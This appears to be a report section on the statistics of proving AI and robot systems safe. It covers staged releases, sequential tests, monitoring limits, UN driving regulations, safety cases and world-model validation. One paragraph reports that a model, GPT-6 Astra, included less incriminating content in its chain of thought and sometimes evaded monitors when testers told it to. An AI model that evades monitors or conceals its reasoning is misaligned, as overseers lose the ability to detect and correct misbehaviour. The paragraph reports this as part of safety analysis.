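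### Conversations outside the study

The main study of Williams and colleagues covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. They left out:

- people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, a setting that users choose for individual conversations
- OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build products on the models
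- Codex, apart from the separate test of simulated tools
- conversations with attached files.

They say that their estimates best represent the traffic that remains. A claim about all users would need evidence that the missing traffic has similar failure rates. The rates could differ because people may choose a Temporary Chat for more sensitive subjects, and because products built through the API give the model instructions and tools that ChatGPT doesn't.

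The check after release can't detect such a difference, because it leaves out the same traffic. Suppose 60% of all replies fall within the study and contain 10 failures per 100,000, while the other 40% contain 100 per 100,000. The forecast and the measured rate would both be 10, so the forecast would look perfect, but the rate across all replies would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. To find this out, OpenAI would need at least a small random sample of the missing traffic, and it would have to ask users for permission to include some of it. Some would refuse, and their conversations might differ from the rest.

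### Staged release

In a *staged release*, the developer installs a new version on a small part of the fleet, measures how it performs, and continues only if the results are good enough. This limits the harm from a bad version. If the warehouse company updates 20 robots first, a bad update can make at most 20 robots fail before the company can stop the release.

The evidence from each stage of a release depends on who uses the model at that stage. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. OpenAI had also restricted internal use of Astra models for a period before making them more widely available within the company as coding agents. Both restrictions may be sensible ways to limit harm, but neither group of early users is a random sample of the model's eventual users.

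Volunteers tend to be keen and skilled, and they may forgive or work around problems that would stop other users. Companies also tend to start at easy sites. Suppose that four of the 200 warehouse robots have delays above 100 milliseconds, all at badly connected sites. A first stage of 20 robots at the best-connected site would include none of them. A random 20 would have a 35% chance of including at least one, and a random 60 would have a 76% chance.

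The remedy is easy to apply when the change is a software update. The company can update all 200 robots in stages, in random order. Each stage is then a random sample of the fleet, and the robots not yet updated provide a comparison over the same weeks. Comparing last month's failures with this month's would mix the effect of the update with other changes, such as the start of a busy season. The company can leave out sites that are too dangerous for an early trial, but the early results then provide no evidence about those sites.

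### A test that can stop at any time

During a staged release, the company wants to check the results every day and stop as soon as they are bad. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way. At the 5% level, it wrongly rejects a good version 5% of the time if the company runs it once, but far more often if the company reruns it after every new result and stops the release the first time the test is significant.

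A *sequential test* remains valid however often the company looks. Suppose a company with a large fleet wants to know whether at most 1% of deployments fail, and would be seriously worried by a rate of 5%. It picks deployments at random and records one run in each. The evidence against the 1% claim starts at 1. After each run, the company multiplies it by the probability of that result at a rate of 5% divided by its probability at 1%:

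- a failure multiplies the evidence by 0.05/0.01 = 5
- a pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96.

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. At lower rates it tends to shrink. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. The company can therefore reject the claim as soon as the evidence reaches 20. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses the same inequality for a related test.

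With three failures in 47 runs, the evidence is 5³ × 0.9596⁴⁴ ≈ 20.4, just enough to stop the test. If the third failure came one run later, the evidence would be 19.5 and the test would continue.

| Failures so far | Enough to reject if they occur within |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 runs |
| 3 | 47 runs |
| 4 | 87 runs |
| 5 | 127 runs |

If the true rate is 5%, the company will need between 73 and 112 runs on average to reject the claim. If the evidence instead falls to 1/20, the company can rule out a rate of 5% or more at the same level of confidence, but it has not shown that the rate is below 1%. Reaching 1/20 takes 73 passes in a row, 14 more than the fixed sample in the previous section, because this test lets the company stop at any point.

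Each run must come from a different, randomly chosen deployment. A bad deployment can pass a single run, so the test measures the average failure rate across deployments. This equals the share of bad deployments only if every deployment either always fails or never fails.

### Certifying updates before they act

Each software update needs another test, and each test adds to the chance that a company will approve an unsafe version at some point. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe version, and every version is unsafe, the chance of at least one wrong approval exceeds 50% after 14 updates. Tangri and Calliess use a method called Dejavu to set a single limit on this chance for the system's whole life and to evaluate each new policy before it has acted in the real environment.

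The method uses records of a policy that is already running safely to estimate how a new one would perform. Suppose a warehouse robot's current program chooses at random at a busy crossing, waiting half the time and driving on half the time. It never collides when it waits and collides in 10% of cases when it drives on, so its overall collision rate is 5%. A new program would drive on only 20% of the time. Each recorded case of driving on gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the estimated collision rate for the new program is 0.4 × 5% = 2%. This is the importance weighting described earlier, applied to the program's actions instead of the environments. Over a longer run, the method multiplies the weights of successive decisions.

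The company cannot learn anything this way about actions that the current program never takes. For the same reason, Dejavu works best when each update stays close to the policy it replaces.

Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected harm, such as its discounted number of collisions per run. It adds records until the bound falls below the limit or it reaches a cap on data. Only policies that pass go into use. To keep the lifetime risk of approving an unsafe policy within α, the simplest schedule gives successive tests α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which never add up to more than α. Dejavu wastes less of α by passing an approved policy's share on to later tests.

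The simulator used to train the new policy does not affect this guarantee. If the simulator is poor, fewer candidates pass or each one needs more real data. At least for updates, the method therefore avoids having to generalize from a nominal environment to the fleet. It can't help with a first release, because it needs a safe policy already in use. The guarantee also covers an average, and to apply it to a fleet, the company would need records from randomly chosen deployments.

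Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu 20 times on each of three tasks: running fast without breaking a speed limit, reaching a goal without entering hazard zones, and crossing a frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. In all three, Dejavu stayed within its allowed 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, and it earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the production environment earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

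The "production" environment in these experiments was another simulator with different settings, such as stronger motors, so the results don't yet show that the method works on real machines. The guarantee also requires that the weights never exceed a cap. A diagnostic that equals 1 when this condition holds averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks, so the condition failed to some extent in each. Capping the weights makes a new policy look safer than it is. The policies were safe in these experiments, but the proof does not strictly cover these runs. The proof also assumes independent runs in an unchanging environment, which is not true of a fleet that wears out or moves to new sites.

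### What monitoring cannot do

Monitoring needs failures to work with. The sequential test can't reject a bad version until at least two deployments have failed, and usually more. That may be acceptable for a chat model that fabricates a fact, but not for a robot that crushes someone's hand. Where one failure is too many, the developer needs the evidence before release, and monitoring can only limit how often the failure recurs. (The next section covers the legal duties to monitor.)

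The forecast and the early check are both likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a hundred million real conversations would contain about ten. Developers can look for such failures with deliberately hostile tests, but those tests don't show how often the failures happen in real use.

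Both the forecast and the measured rate miss failures that nobody records, however common they are. A robot with a bad network connection may send no logs, and a grader may overlook a harmful reply. If the graders catch only half of all failures, the forecast and the measured rate will agree, but both will be half the true rate. To detect this, someone has to examine a random sample of the replies that the graders passed.

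Graders often rely on a language model's chain of thought to recognise deception. OpenAI monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A later model could therefore have a lower rate of recorded misbehaviour without behaving any better.

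## What regulations and safety cases require

Vehicle regulators already require some of the evidence described so far, including monitoring after release. In June 2026 the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both cover automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under stated conditions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation is binding in the places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries in a wider group, including the United States and China, can choose to adopt.

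As of October 2026, Regulation 185 is not in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

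Regulation 185 leaves much of the testing to the manufacturer. Minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An older rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), has been in force since September 2024 and has a detailed annex on simulation. It covers driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for the vehicle.

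### Fidelity and representativeness in the two regulations

The table sorts the main provisions by the error they address. The wording on coverage is from Regulation 185 itself, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The other two entries for Regulation 185 use UN News' summary. "ODD" stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work.

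| Regulation and subject | Operative words | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 185, virtual testing | "strict credibility criteria" | Fidelity |
| 185, range of conditions | "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" | Representativeness of surroundings |
| 185, monitoring | "continuous performance monitoring and reporting" | Both |
| 171, accuracy of the simulator | Tolerance "acceptable for the test objective" | Fidelity |
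| 171, scenarios for checking the simulator | Cover the system's limits "to the maximum possible extent" | Fidelity, over a range |
| 171, uncertain parameters | "a distribution and/or confidence intervals" | Mainly fidelity |
| 171, road tests | "different time-of-day and light intensity" | Representativeness of surroundings |
| 171, test vehicle | "A vehicle representative of the vehicle type" | Representativeness of vehicles |
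| 171, monitoring | "in-service monitoring" by the manufacturer | Both |

The coverage requirement in Regulation 185 comes closest to testing the representativeness assumption. A manufacturer that tested only on dry roads at noon could hardly claim reasonable coverage of a domain that includes rain and darkness. But coverage concerns the range of conditions, not how often each occurs, so it doesn't by itself support a failure rate for the fleet. Foretellix, which sells software for this kind of testing, concludes that manufacturers need coverage metrics and targets, but the text it quotes requires only that they explain how they select scenarios.

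The simulation annex of Regulation 171 is mostly about fidelity, and most of its provisions say "should" instead of "shall". If simulated results do not sufficiently match physical tests, the assessor may ask the manufacturer to repeat either the simulations or the physical tests. The annex also recommends a sensitivity analysis to find the parameters that most affect the results, which could help a manufacturer decide which differences between vehicles matter. However, the annex describes checking the simulator under "small variations of the parameters", and small variations around 60 milliseconds would not reveal the warehouse program's limit at 100 milliseconds.

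The provision on uncertain parameters could be more useful. If the warehouse company ran its simulator with the distribution of delays across all 200 robots, it would find the fleet's 2.3% failure rate. But the annex doesn't require the distribution to describe a fleet. A company could measure one robot's delay as 60 milliseconds, give or take 2, and run the simulator over that range without seeing a failure.

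UNECE's Regulation 171 handles differences between vehicles by grouping them into types. Vehicles of the same type do not differ in the design of the assistance system or in features that significantly influence its performance. The manufacturer submits one representative vehicle for the approval tests. This accounts for differences in design, such as two versions of a camera, but not for worn brakes or a misaligned sensor. However, the regulation's definition of detection range has to allow for the deterioration of sensors over the vehicle's lifetime.

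It is less clear what Regulation 185 requires. Neither Inside Global Tech nor Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists a requirement about differences between vehicles of one type, but these are short summaries and may have omitted one. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors vary the manufacturer's test conditions, including parameter ranges and assumptions about the environment, to verify that the manufacturer's evidence "is representative". This would directly check the assumption, but assessors would choose the variations without necessarily knowing how the vehicles in use differ.

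Official guidance is unlikely to fill the gap, because the May 2026 draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) supports the two texts "without introducing new obligations".

Monitoring can reveal both errors, but only through the events counted under the rules. Regulation 171 defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that happens with the assistance system switched on and either injures someone badly enough to need medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar device. A count of these collisions would not include a vehicle that has a failing sensor but has not yet crashed.

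### A safety case for a digital twin

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a top-level claim into narrower claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results. It also includes the reasons why the evidence is enough to support the narrower claims, and why those claims are enough to support the top-level one.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, apply this structure to a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulator for training and testing AI agents that direct aircraft. The twin covers the London Area Control Centre's airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. The top-level claim is that the twin has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses. This claim is about the simulator, so a claim that any particular agent is safe would need a further case.

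The argument has four parts, which cover how well the collected data match the real world, how well the virtual airspace matches that data, how well predicted flight paths match replayed ones, and the AI agents that use the twin. Because each part builds on the one before, the team can trace an error to the stage that caused it. For example, the twin treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at that speed. This error arises in the virtual airspace, so a better flight-path predictor would not remove it.

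One of the narrower claims is that the twin reproduces the range of behaviour of descending Boeing 737-800s. The evidence is the statistical distance between simulated and real airspeeds. Keane and colleagues record the assumption that airspeed is a relevant quantity to compare, and justify it on the grounds that the twin's model learns airspeed directly and that airspeed indicates how far the aircraft has travelled.

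This case requires the team to show that its data are representative, meaning that they come from the airspace and traffic the twin is meant to cover and are recent enough. With fixed limits, the twin could warn agents when conditions fall outside that domain. Keane and colleagues also require separate evidence for different manoeuvres and aircraft types, since accuracy averaged over all flights is not enough. This is similar to the difference between a claim about the fleet average and a claim about each group in the fleet.

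The case also shows where evidence is still missing. The flight-path predictor's training data currently come from July to September 2019, so its accuracy in winter or in present-day traffic has to be tested separately. The project has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, which should make this possible. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured, and they describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce.

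### The assumption as a separate claim

In this scheme, an assumption needs only to be stated and, ideally, justified, whereas a claim needs evidence. A company that lists representativeness as an assumption discloses it but doesn't commit to testing it. The company should therefore present representativeness as a claim and state its *conditions of defeat*, the observations that would make the company withdraw the claim.

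Suppose the warehouse company wants to claim that its robots fail in under 0.3% of runs on average. As shown earlier, the total error splits into a fidelity error and a representativeness error, so the safety case needs a claim that limits each error and a third that limits the failure rate in simulation. The company could allow 0.1 percentage points for each of the three.

| Claim | Evidence | Conditions of defeat |
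|---|---|---|
| The program fails in at most 0.1% of simulated runs at 60 ms | Independent simulated runs | A change to the program or the simulator; a fault that made runs repeat |
| A real robot at 60 ms fails at most 0.1 points more often than the simulated one | Paired runs at 60 ms | A new version of the program; more false clearances than the margin allows |
| The fleet's average failure rate is at most 0.1 points above the real rate at 60 ms | Measured delays, and tests across their range | A robot with a delay beyond the tested range; a newly found factor that affects collisions; robots that stop reporting |

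The original 1,000 clean runs can't support the first claim, because their upper bound of 0.3% equals the whole allowance. The company would need about 3,000 clean runs to show a failure rate under 0.1% with 95% confidence. If all three claims have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, each claim needs 98.3% confidence, which raises the number of clean runs needed for the first claim to about 4,100.

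The third claim is strict, because one robot in 200 that fails on every run adds 0.5 percentage points to the fleet's average failure rate, five times the allowance. The company should therefore measure the delay on all 200 robots instead of a sample. Tests at the longest delays it finds would then probably defeat the claim before release.

Someone also has to watch for conditions that would make a claim in the safety case false. If nobody checks whether delays have grown since the last measurement, the third claim can become false while the safety case on file stays unchanged.

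### When a learned simulator's verdict counts

Some developers now test robots and vehicles in *world models*, which are simulators learned from data. Many of these simulators generate video of what would happen after each action. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels that such a simulator should pass, in order, before its results count as safety evidence.

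| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks realistic and stays coherent over time |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results |
| L2 | Reactions are valid within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them |
| L3 | The developer can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the policy under test |
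| L4 | Within the declared conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality |

L0 and L1 support no claim about real behaviour. Oefinger and colleagues measured both levels, and part of L2, on the driving models Vista and Epona. The model with the better video quality was worse at following the commanded actions. With only two models, this reversal could easily occur by chance, but it shows that a simulator with better video can still follow commands less accurately.

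The warehouse simulator was built by hand, so the levels apply to it only by analogy. Running it 1,000 times at a 60-millisecond delay, without comparison to a real robot, would reach L1 at most. If the company checked the simulator against a real robot at 60 milliseconds and declared it valid only at that delay, it could meet the main requirement of L2. If it also tested several control programs in the simulator and on the robot, and learned to attribute failures, it could reach L4 for that single delay.

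Even the highest level therefore allows validation in only one environment, since no level requires the declared conditions to include the fleet's. L2 does keep the assumption from going unnoticed, because a simulator declared valid only at 60 milliseconds would have to reject a test at 105. The evidence for L4 is also a correlation between simulated and real outcomes, which can be perfect even when the simulated failure rate is far from the real one, as the four control programs showed earlier.

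Oefinger and colleagues offer the levels as a shared vocabulary, not a mandatory standard. They derived the levels from first principles and by analogy with older methods, and have not yet shown that the levels are in the right order or sufficient together. L2 depends on detecting inputs outside the declared conditions, and general methods for doing this do not yet exist for all kinds of robot.

### Three versions of the warehouse claim

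The company can make an honest claim with whatever evidence it has, provided that the wording matches.

| Scope | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment | "In our simulator, at a delay of 60 ms and the other settings listed, this version of the program fails in under 0.3% of runs." | 1,000 clean, independent simulated runs |
| Stated range | "At any delay up to 80 ms, within the other limits listed, a robot running this version fails in under 0.3% of runs. It stops if its delay exceeds 80 ms." | Clean runs across the range, real runs to check the simulator there, and tests of the automatic stop |
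| Sampled fleet | "The 200 robots on our register this month fail in under 0.3% of runs on average." | 1,000 clean real runs, each on a robot drawn at random from all 200 |

The company can save effort on the stated range by showing that longer delays are never safer. A thousand runs at 80 milliseconds without a failure would then cover every shorter delay. With the sharp limit at 100 milliseconds, the program would pass. With the S-shaped curve, it would fail about 18 of the thousand runs, and the company would have to choose a lower maximum delay.

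The company can support the sampled-fleet claim without a simulator. It picks a robot at random from all 200 before each run, so every run has the fleet's average chance of failing and the usual zero-failure bound applies. This takes as many runs as the original simulation, or about five per robot on average. The main difficulty is reaching robots at many sites.

A claim about individual robots requires far more evidence. If 54 randomly chosen robots each completed 1,000 real runs without a collision, the company could say with 95% confidence that at most nine of the 200 fail in at least 0.3% of their runs. At 50 runs a day, each robot would need 20 days to do its part of the 54,000 runs, so the company could realistically collect this evidence only from ordinary work after release.

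### Who should carry the burden

Regulators have good reason to want evidence that covers more than the tested setting, because a good average safety record does not protect people in places where the vehicles perform badly. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) gives the example of a system tested only in Greenwich and Coventry, which would not justify approving it for an untested route in Milton Keynes. The report argues that roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable in the foreseeable future.

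The case for type approval with monitoring is that no manufacturer can test a million cars one by one. Factories can keep vehicles of one design very similar, so a test of one is good evidence about the rest, at least when they are new. Roads, traffic and software change after approval, so a test of every vehicle would soon be out of date. Heavy requirements can also delay systems that are safer than human drivers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft, specifically including views on technical feasibility and the effect on innovation.

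The developers' argument is strongest for differences that a factory controls and weakest for those that develop in use, such as worn brakes and dirty sensors. Monitoring helps with the latter, but often only after someone has been hurt. A regulator can get evidence about the whole fleet without testing every vehicle, because the sample it needs hardly depends on the fleet's size. If 59 randomly chosen vehicles all pass, the 5% bound on the share that would fail is the same for ten thousand cars as for a million. A regulator could test such a sample of vehicles in use, including old ones, as well as the single vehicle the manufacturer submits.

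The UN forum has a chance to consider this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's working group has asked for authority to draft at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, with final proposals due by January 2029.
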